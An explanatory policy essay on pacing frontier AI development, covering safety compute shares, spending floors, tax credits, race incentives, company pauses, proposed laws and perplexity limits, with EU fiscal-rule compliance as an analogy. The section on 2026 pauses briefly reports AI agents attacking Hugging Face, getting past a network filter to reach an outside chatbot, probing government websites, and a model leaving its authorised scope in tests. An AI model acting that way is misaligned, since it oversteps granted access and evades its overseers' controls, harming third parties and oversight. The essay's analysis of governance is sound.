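*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of the accounts an AI company might publish. In it, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D, 4% to other R&D, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, and 21% to serving customers, while 7% is idle. If all of the other R&D is safety research, the company could honestly report its safety share as 6% of R&D compute, 4% of all compute, or 8% of all compute if it also counts the misuse classifiers.

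Deciding what belongs in each category is harder. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that a crisp definition is difficult. Under their rule, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would probably be capabilities research, because it also makes a better product, though the team that developed it might sincerely call it safety research. A narrower definition of safety research gives a lower share, and people who quote these figures rarely say which definition they used.

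Measuring safety effort by compute can also give a very different result from measuring it by staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies track researcher headcount and the distribution of compute as separate metrics, and considers both relatively straightforward. A team that writes safety policies needs many people and few chips, while two or three researchers running a training experiment may need thousands of chips. Headcount may also become less informative as AI does more of the research. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, but Scripps News reports that about 30,000 AI agents are doing research and engineering work there at any one time, and some may be working on safety. A share of the budget would combine people and chips, but it depends on how a company prices compute it already owns.

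### Should there be a minimum?

The economic argument for a floor on safety spending is that safety research benefits the public more than it benefits the company that pays for it. Haykel calls this a positive externality in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, an article for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and adds that developers may also think such research slows their products down. A company that alone spends heavily on safety risks falling behind its competitors. A floor for every company would reduce that disadvantage, which is why Hinton thought companies might accept one.

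A legal floor would also be harder to abandon than a pledge. OpenAI could break up the Superalignment team without asking anyone outside the company, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four large developers have weakened or dropped promises to pause dangerous development. A floor would give a safety team a claim on compute even without a co-founder to argue for it.

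*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models how to divide compute when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In its model, committing to a constant share for safety in advance has only a small downside, as long as safety work doesn't also advance capabilities. The main scenario starts with 5% of compute for safety and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving more compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. With a starting chance of 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on the scenario's assumptions, including the starting chances.

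The condition about capabilities is hard to meet because much safety research also helps capabilities. A spending floor would give companies a reason to classify mixed projects as safety. Dean and Larsen list such misclassification among the attacks that worry them most, and warn that it can happen without deliberate deception. Relabelling is still a prediction, because the promises so far have been voluntary and no company has needed to relabel anything to satisfy a regulator. But the prediction is easy to believe, because there are already many honest answers to what counts as safety spending.

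A floor also doesn't ensure that safety work is good. A company could meet its quota by running the same safety test thousands of times, and even a sincere company could spend it on a weak idea. A floor would push companies to separate safety work from other research so that they could count it. The Information reported in 2024 that several safety specialists thought separating the Superalignment team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a problem all along. Anthropic made a related point when it disputed Glass.ai's count, saying that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". That may be true, but it's also a convenient answer for a company that doesn't want to be measured.

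These objections are weaker against a low floor, such as the 5% the AI Futures Project would start with. But compliance would still depend on the definitions. If R&D takes two-thirds of a company's compute, 6% of its R&D compute is only 4% of its total compute. A company with Anthropic's July figure would therefore meet a 5% floor on R&D compute but miss a 5% floor on total compute.

### Paying companies to spend more

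Haykel proposes a voluntary tax credit instead. A developer of frontier models could claim 25% of its spending on qualifying research if it spent more than the year before. It would also have to publish its findings and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme. Each company's minimum would be based on its own past spending, so there would be no need to choose one correct share for every company.

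The previous year's spending determines whether a company qualifies, but in Haykel's example the credit then covers all of the current year's qualifying spending. An imaginary company with $40 million of qualifying research gets 25% of that, or $10 million. If it had spent $39 million the year before, the government would be offering $10 million for an extra $1 million of research. A 25% credit on the increase alone would cost taxpayers only $250,000, but it would give companies a much weaker reason to take part, since any increase this year raises the amount they must beat next year.

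It is also unclear what the company in the example receives, because Haykel calls the $10 million a credit but also describes it as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, exempting $10 million of income would save the company $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent. A developer operating at a loss would save nothing under a simple exemption, so Haykel suggests the credit could be refundable or transferable.

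The publication requirement is the best answer here to the problem of quality, because outsiders could judge the research as well as the amount spent. Companies could still relabel a good deal of ordinary product research as safety research, because the qualifying areas include data privacy, fairness and collaboration between humans and AI. This problem might be worse with a credit than under a floor, because the government would pay companies to relabel, whereas under a floor relabelling only saves them from changing their plans.

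The credit is also weak for fast-growing AI companies. A company whose total AI spending quadrupled in a year could let safety's share fall from 5% to just over 1.25% and still qualify, because it would have spent slightly more on safety than the year before.

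## Have AI developers kept limits that nobody enforces?

AI companies have sometimes held back training runs and models when no law required it. But no developer, including OpenAI with its 20% compute pledge, is publicly known to have set a number in advance and kept to it once doing so put the company at a disadvantage. Promises to pause under stated conditions have been little more reliable, because the companies that set the conditions can change them.

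### The incentive to race

Suppose two companies each decide whether to hold back or race. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number means an outcome the company prefers. Company A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

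The result assumes that the companies choose only once, that neither can observe the other, and that nobody penalises racing. Adding a penalty is the most direct way to change the result. A fine worth more than 1 point makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, provided the regulator catches every company that races. If it catches only half of them, the fine must be worth more than 2 points.

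Repetition can have a similar effect without a regulator. Suppose each company holds back until it sees the other race, and then races for good. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. A company that always holds back can expect 3/(1 − δ) in total, while one that races gets 4 now and 2 in every later round. Holding back pays if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \geq \frac{1}{2}.$$

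But a company can only respond to racing that it notices. If it notices with probability q, the condition becomes δ(1 + q) ≥ 1. With an 80% chance of another round (δ = 0.8), it must notice at least a quarter of the time, and with a 60% chance, at least two-thirds of the time. Below 50%, the condition fails even if it always notices. This is discouraging for AI, because a company that expects to win outright with its next model has little reason to care how its rivals respond afterwards.

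Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks caution benefits a company more than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. The dilemma would disappear if caution won enough recruits and customers to be worth more than 1 point. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". The employees who signed the July 2026 open letter likewise described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

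### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

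OpenAI had already added its own condition in April 2025. Under its Preparedness Framework, it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's condition depends on what a rival does, like the strategy that can sustain restraint over repeated rounds. To apply it, OpenAI needs to know what its rivals are doing, but Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. Anthropic's condition depends on its position in the race. Even if every rival held back, Anthropic could continue unless it was well ahead. Amodei says American frontier companies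 are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead its policy requires for restraint.

Neither company broke a promise by changing its policy. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but this is only a partial remedy. The AI blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy the rule. The state may therefore be unable to enforce promises that appear only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

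### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI also showed restraint in 2026 that a simple prisoner's dilemma wouldn't predict. After its agents attacked the AI model hosting company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

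In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got past a network filter during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026), while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Soon afterwards OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

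Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that Amodei said no security incident was behind the decision.

| Restraint | What set it off | How long it lasted | What outsiders could check |
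|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | The attack, which outside researchers investigated, but not the pause |
| OpenAI's September pause | Agents evading controls | No end date announced | Little beyond OpenAI's own statements |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | No new release date announced | Whether the model was on sale |
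| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | A mention in its share prospectus |

None of these decisions followed from a numerical limit the company had published beforehand. OpenAI made all of its decisions after its systems had misbehaved, when continuing could have led to more break-ins, lawsuits and regulation. In the table of payoffs, such an incident lowers the value of racing. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop after a failure, but weak evidence that it would stop at an agreed limit when nothing had gone wrong.

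Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, but harder to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic did move something, because the company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. Securities law gives Anthropic a reason to be honest about the delay, but doesn't require it to wait.

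Outside evaluators could do more. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving them access like an employee's so that they could verify its safety promises, and OpenAI made the same commitment. One of Anthropic's evaluators, the non-profit METR, found that the pace of Anthropic's capability gains had almost doubled in a year, although Anthropic kept much of the evidence private for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. thezvi thinks neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

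Amodei and Tech Trenches also disagree about how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic still released new models in September and November. But Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That is a lot of staff to reassign if the company only wants publicity.

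Rivals didn't necessarily slow down in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article hostile to Amodei's proposals.

Anthropic has set itself one numerical limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. He imagines that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the real delay could be shorter because researchers could keep using older models. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment. It also decides which work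 counts as safety, so it could formally comply while much of the research continued.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). None of these provisions is a numerical limit on training.

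Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported at the time. Even Amodei, who supports it, writes only that it "advocated" steps similar to his own plan for evaluators. A signatory that ignored the accord would not be fined, though it would risk some embarrassment and perhaps a quarrel with the president.

The accord could still help companies observe one another. An auditor who sees every signatory's controls could reassure each company that the others are keeping their word, if the companies grant access and publish enough of the findings. The accord has also given the companies an occasion to discuss common standards. Altman cited it when he backed OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity as a shared measure.

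### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's essay of 30 November went beyond voluntary measures and proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI and Mynavi News describe the principles in detail. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

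Only the fourth principle includes a number. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Amodei intends the wait to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each new model first. Over Häggström's six generations, the waits would total 360 to 540 days.

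For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. If a model crossed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety, the authorities could stop its training or deployment. He suggests no values and would leave them to a qualified agency, so nobody can yet say whether the thresholds would restrain current developers.

A law of this kind would add the penalty missing from the table of payoffs. Amodei wants one for a similar reason, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. But Diario TI reports that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws, and that Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI says the company lobbies for minimal oversight.

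### OpenAI's proposed limit on capability

Later that day, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, as Jakub Pachocki had eight days earlier.

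A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If it gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N in a test text of N tokens, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}.$$

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Better prediction lowers both numbers, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. The scores below come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and the abilities listed with them come from that article and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into a typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

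| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major advances, not yet identified |

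A limit on perplexity would have one clear advantage over a limit on compute, because it would account for much of the improvement that comes from better algorithms. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, makes this argument in a comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

But perplexity misses much of what happens after pretraining. thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. This is probably why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

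Comparing companies is also difficult because they use different training data and divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's scores come from its own private code, which outsiders can't use to check them. The steps in the table are small, and the level at which the mathematical results appeared is only 0.06 to 0.08 away from the level at which OpenAI expects the next major advances. If two companies' tests differed by that much, one company could be over a common limit while the other, with an equally capable model, was under it.

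Pachocki gives one example of a milestone that could lift the first limit: a successor to the tools now used to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal doesn't fix the milestone or specify who would verify it. Altman and Brockman's statement doesn't settle these points either, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that it sets no first limit and no consequence for a company that crosses it. Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure, but he wants what happens at each threshold to be set by law, while OpenAI relies on standards agreed between companies.

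### The case against pacing

Some opponents think pacing would protect the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shape the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also objects that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who could shut AI systems down. Amodei's law would spare smaller companies, which partly answers the first complaint, but a start-up that reached the frontier would have to follow rules its larger rivals had helped write.

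Others fear losing to China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei also opposes a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow down a little. He sometimes puts that lead at 6 to 12 months. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept going and American companies made little progress in the meantime.

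On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They seek to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. They also claim that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when the heads of the other companies publicly supported Amodei's first essay.

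Public support for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when the essay contained no common number and the companies kept releasing models. A shared perplexity limit would be easier to challenge in court, because competitors would have agreed not to improve their products beyond a stated point. The companies could reply that the limit was meant for safety, but according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that rivals may not decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous".

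The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to companies agreeing privately to slow down. Yet a company has the least reason to maintain a slowdown when it acts alone, and a private agreement might make the slowdown last. Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

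## How often do European governments keep to their deficit and debt limits?

Since 1998, the governments of the European Union have kept to their common budget limits a little more than half the time. They agreed to these limits in the 1997 Stability and Growth Pact, which was meant to protect the planned common currency. The European Central Bank sets interest rates for all the countries that use the euro, while each government decides its own taxes and spending, so one government's debt crisis can spread to the rest. Unlike AI companies' pledges, the Pact comes with official statistics, regular inspections and the possibility of fines.

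### The four rules

Under the two original and best-known limits, a government's deficit should be at most 3% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) and its debt at most 60% of GDP. A government with a higher debt has to reduce it fast enough.

The two numbers fit together only at a certain rate of growth. If a government runs the same deficit every year, as a share of GDP, its debt eventually settles at roughly

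$$\text{debt ratio} \approx \frac{\text{deficit ratio}}{\text{growth rate of GDP in money terms}}.$$

If a government runs a deficit of 3% of GDP every year and the economy grows by 5% a year, its debt settles at 60% of GDP. *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules* (Larch and Santacroce, 2020) notes that growth was around 5% in the early years of the Stability and Growth Pact, so a government that kept to the deficit limit would also satisfy the debt rule. At 3% growth, the same deficit leads to a debt of 100% of GDP. Growth later slowed, and by 2011 a deficit just under 3% was no longer enough to keep debt falling.

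A recession can also push a government over a plain deficit limit without any decision on its part, because tax revenue falls and spending on unemployment benefits rises. A reform in 2005 shifted attention to the budget balance corrected for the economic cycle, and later to the structural balance, which also leaves out one-off measures. Each government had to move towards a medium-term objective for this balance. But nobody can observe the economic cycle directly, and booms are especially hard to recognise while they last. In 2011 another reform added an expenditure rule, which limits spending growth to the economy's estimated long-run growth rate.

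The 2024 reform kept the 3% deficit limit and the 60% debt limit but based routine supervision on one measure, the growth of net expenditure. The European Commission defines this as government spending minus interest payments, one-off measures, cyclical unemployment benefits, and spending on projects that the EU funds fully or partly. The measure also subtracts revenue from new tax measures, so a government can spend more if it raises taxes. Each government agrees a spending path for four years, or longer if it promises reforms and investment. The Commission records any deviation from the path in a "control account". For a country with debt above 60% of GDP, a deviation of 0.3% of GDP in one year, or 0.6% in total, can start the process that leads to sanctions, according to the European Commission (2026).

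The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an independent body that advises the Commission, scores every country on all four rules. The table simplifies the definitions in the Board's *Compliance Tracker*.

| Rule | A country passed until 2024 if | A country passes from 2025 if |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | Its deficit was at most 3% of GDP, or at most 3.5% for a single year | The same |
| Debt | Its debt was below 60% of GDP, or the excess had fallen by a twentieth a year on average over three years | Its debt is at most 60%, or falls by 0.5 points (if between 60% and 90%) or 1 point (if above 90%) |
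| Structural balance | It had reached its medium-term objective, or improved by 0.5% of GDP that year | Its structural deficit is at most 1.5% of GDP, or its structural balance before interest improves by 0.4 points (0.25 with an extended adjustment period) |
| Expenditure | Net spending grew no faster than long-run growth, less a margin for countries that still had to adjust | Net spending grows no faster than the limit set by the Council of national ministers |

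These scores measure whether a country's figures met the limits, not whether it complied legally. Scores from before and after 2025 are not fully comparable, because the debt test became much easier for some countries. Italy's debt, for example, was 134.3% of GDP at the end of 2024. The old test would have required that ratio to fall by about 3.7 percentage points a year, and the new one requires 1 point.

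### The record since 1998

In the tracker's data for 1998 to 2021, compliance averaged slightly above 50% across all countries, years and rules. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland passed two-thirds or more of their tests, while Portugal, Greece, Italy and France passed a third or less. Countries whose debts averaged more than 90% of GDP in the 2010s complied 33% of the time, compared with 67% for countries with debts below 60%.

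A government that misses its deficit limit year after year ends up with more debt, so high debt must be partly a result of missing the limits, and this pattern doesn't show that it makes governments ignore them. A country with debt below 60% of GDP also passes the debt test automatically, which raises its average compliance.

Governments that missed the limits more often also missed them by larger amounts. Larch and his colleagues had considered whether frequent offenders were missing only narrowly each time, but the data didn't support this.

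Larch and Santacroce break down an earlier version of the data, which ends in 2019 and includes the United Kingdom, by rule and period.

| Rule | 1998–2007 | 2008–2011 | 2012–2019 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 67% | 33% | 77% | 64% |
| Debt | 80% | 59% | 61% | 69% |
| Structural balance | 43% | 34% | 56% | 46% |
| Expenditure | 31% | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| All four | 55% | 42% | 61% | 55% |

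The deficit score halved during the financial crisis and then more than recovered. Much of this change came from the economy, which raises and lowers deficits even when policy stays the same, rather than from changes in how responsibly governments behaved between 2008 and 2012.

Before the crisis, the same effect made public finances look healthier than they were. In 2007 more than 80% of EU countries met both the deficit and debt rules. Far fewer met the structural balance rule, and only a few kept spending growth in line with the economy's long-run growth. Spain and Ireland had budget surpluses that year, when their governments were collecting large revenues from property booms. The booms soon ended, and both countries later needed European rescue loans.

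The expenditure rule did not exist until 2011, so the tracker's scores for earlier years, such as 2007, show whether budgets would have met the rule, not whether governments broke it. The share of countries passing rose after the rule took effect, but this was also a period of austerity, when many governments would have had to restrain spending anyway.

### Who complies now?

According to Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 3.0% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026), 11 of the 27 member states had deficits of 3% of GDP or more in 2025. The largest were in Romania (7.8%), Poland (7.2%), Belgium (5.2%) and France (5.1%). At least 16 countries (59%) therefore kept to the deficit limit, well below the 77% average for 2012 to 2019, even though 2025 was not a crisis year.

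Twelve countries had debts above 60% of GDP. On these figures, Greece easily passes the tracker's new debt test despite having the highest debt in the EU, because its debt fell by 8 percentage points in a year. Spain narrowly fails because its debt fell by about 0.9 points, less than the required 1 point. Belgium, France, Italy and Germany all fail because their debts rose.

The Commission's verdicts follow a different pattern. In November 2026 it assessed the 2027 draft budgets of 17 euro countries. It found eight compliant, two at risk of non-compliance and six at risk of "material" non-compliance, and postponed a full verdict on Bulgaria (EUbusiness, *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances*, 2026). Spain was not among the 17, but Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* lists it among the countries that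 risk materially exceeding their spending limits. The table compares some of these verdicts with Eurostat's figures.

| Country | Deficit in 2025 | Debt in 2025 | Commission's view in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.1% | 115.7% | Compliant |
| Italy | 3.1% | 136.7% | Compliant |
| Germany | 2.9% | 62.8% | At risk of non-compliance |
| Spain | 2.4% | 100.5% | At risk of material non-compliance |
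| Croatia | 3.0% | 55.7% | At risk of material non-compliance |

Bonini (2026), in *I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole*, finds it ironic that Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, which long demanded austerity from others, are now off track while the countries they used to criticise comply. Luxembourg is also at risk of material non-compliance, although its debt is only 26% of GDP.

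The verdicts look strange because they are based on spending growth, measured against agreed paths that start from each country's existing position. France's path lets it reduce a large deficit over several years, so it can comply while its deficit is far above 3%. A country with healthy finances can miss its path by increasing spending too quickly. Ireland, Cyprus and Portugal were expected to miss theirs although their budgets were near balance or in surplus, according to a European Fiscal Board report covered by the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026).

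Independent national watchdogs doubt that governments will keep even to the spending paths. In a survey published in the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026), just over a quarter of them thought their own country likely to meet its 2026 target in full, and only about half found the current paths plausible. By the summer, according to the EU IFI Network, nine of 27 doubted that their country's debt would be falling by the end of the adjustment period. Crichton-Miller (2026), in *European Fiscal Monitor*, reports that some also considered their government's plan not credible even though it formally complied. These are forecasts, and watchdogs may lean towards pessimism, but their staff know the national budget well and have no obvious reason to make their own government look worse than it is.

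### When a limit becomes a target

We can't tell from the compliance rate what governments would have done without the limits. In *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated how deficits would have been distributed without the 3% limit and compared this with the actual distribution. Deficits near 3% were more common than in their estimate, while both large deficits and surpluses were rarer.

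So the limit restrained some governments that would have borrowed more. It may also have encouraged others to borrow more than they otherwise would have, perhaps because a deficit of 2.9% seems acceptable when the official limit is 3%. A simple compliance count would record both changes as successes, or at least not count the second as a failure.

Margins of tolerance seem to have a similar effect. Since 2011, the Commission has treated a country as broadly compliant with the structural balance and expenditure rules if it misses the required adjustment by no more than 0.5% of GDP, in one year or in total over two. In the following years, the average shortfall among countries that missed these rules shrank towards 0.5%. Larch and Santacroce call this a "magnet" effect and think governments were systematically using the margin. The evidence is limited, because an average doesn't show whether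 individual countries clustered at 0.5%, and shortfalls were also shrinking as economies recovered. But their reading is plausible, since finance ministers have little reason to avoid a miss of 0.4% if they know it has no consequences.

The Joint Research Centre suggested a margin of error because different methods of estimating training compute give different results. If regulators announce that they will tolerate a 40% overshoot, developers will probably plan for it, and a cap of 10^26 FLOP will in practice be 1.4 × 10^26. Regulators could avoid this by setting a lower official cap or by requiring developers to use the method that gives the higher estimate.

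### What happens after a breach

The Pact's main sanction is the excessive deficit procedure, set out in Article 126 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its main steps are as follows.

1. The Commission writes a report on a country that has exceeded a limit or plans to.
2. The Council, in which national finance ministers vote, decides whether the country has an excessive deficit. If so, it recommends a correction and sets a deadline.
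3. If the government does too little, the Council can formally decide that it has taken "no effective action".
4. The Council can then give a euro country formal notice to take specific measures.
5. If the country still doesn't comply, the Council can fine it. Countries outside the euro can't be fined under the procedure, but they can lose some EU funds.
6. The Council closes the procedure once the country has corrected its deficit.

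Since the 2024 reform, the EU can fine a government up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until the government acts. For France, the maximum would be about €1.5 billion each time, or €3 billion a year. France's 2025 deficit was about €152 billion, so a government might well prefer the fine to spending cuts.

The EU has never fined a country or suspended its funds under the excessive deficit procedure, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026).

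The first serious test came in November 2003. Germany and France had both exceeded the 3% deficit limit, and the Commission proposed moving their procedures a step closer to sanctions. The Council refused and put the procedures on hold. The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that the Council could fail to agree on a Commission recommendation, but could not suspend the procedure and set its own terms instead. The ruling made little practical difference by then, as neither country paid a fine and the governments agreed in 2005 to make the rules more flexible.

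The ministers had a conflict of interest. A minister who votes for sanctions against another country may need that country's vote a few years later, and in this case the two offenders were the largest economies in the euro area. In 2011 the EU tried to solve this by changing the voting rule for some sanctions, so that a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of governments voted against it.

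Spain and Portugal tested the new system in 2016. The Council decided in July that neither had taken effective action, which should have led to fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. The new system made it hard for governments to block a fine, but the Commission could still recommend a lower one. It recommended zero, citing the difficult economic conditions and the two countries' reforms, and the Council agreed in August.

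The EU has, however, fined governments for false statistics. Spain had to pay about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported health spending, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 because the state of Salzburg had misreported its debt. These fines were small and concerned past conduct by regional authorities. They were also much easier to justify than fines for large deficits, because a recession can excuse a large deficit but not a false report. Similarly, fining an AI company for reporting the wrong compute figure may be politically easier than stopping it from training a valuable model.

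Accurate figures depend on someone outside the government checking them. Governments send their deficit and debt data twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which examines the accounts behind them. In October 2026 Eurostat expressed a reservation about Bulgaria's figures because it was still discussing how to record some of the Bulgarian road agency's operations. Bulgaria counts those operations as adding 0.6% of GDP to its 2025 deficit.

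In November 2026 ten countries were under the excessive deficit procedure. The Commission was holding eight of these cases "in abeyance", meaning they stayed open with no further steps for the moment. It asked the Council to decide that Bulgaria and Hungary had taken no effective action. According to Yeni Şafak, that decision would let the Commission propose new deficit-reduction paths and the suspension of some EU funding. If the Council agrees and the Commission proposes a suspension, the first under the procedure could come soon, but Spain and Portugal reached the same stage and paid nothing.

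The Commission can also avoid confrontation by not opening a procedure. In June 2026 it decided not to propose one for Slovenia, citing uncertainty, although both its own forecasts and the Slovenian government's put the deficit above 3%. *Evropski fiskalni odbor kritičen do odločitve Bruslja glede Slovenije*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur.com, adds that the Commission knew parliament had since passed measures that would increase the deficit further. Pieter Hasekamp, who chairs the European Fiscal Board, said that the conditions for a procedure had technically been met, according to Delo's *Se bo Slovenija jeseni ognila bruseljskemu postopku?*

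### Does the procedure work without fines?

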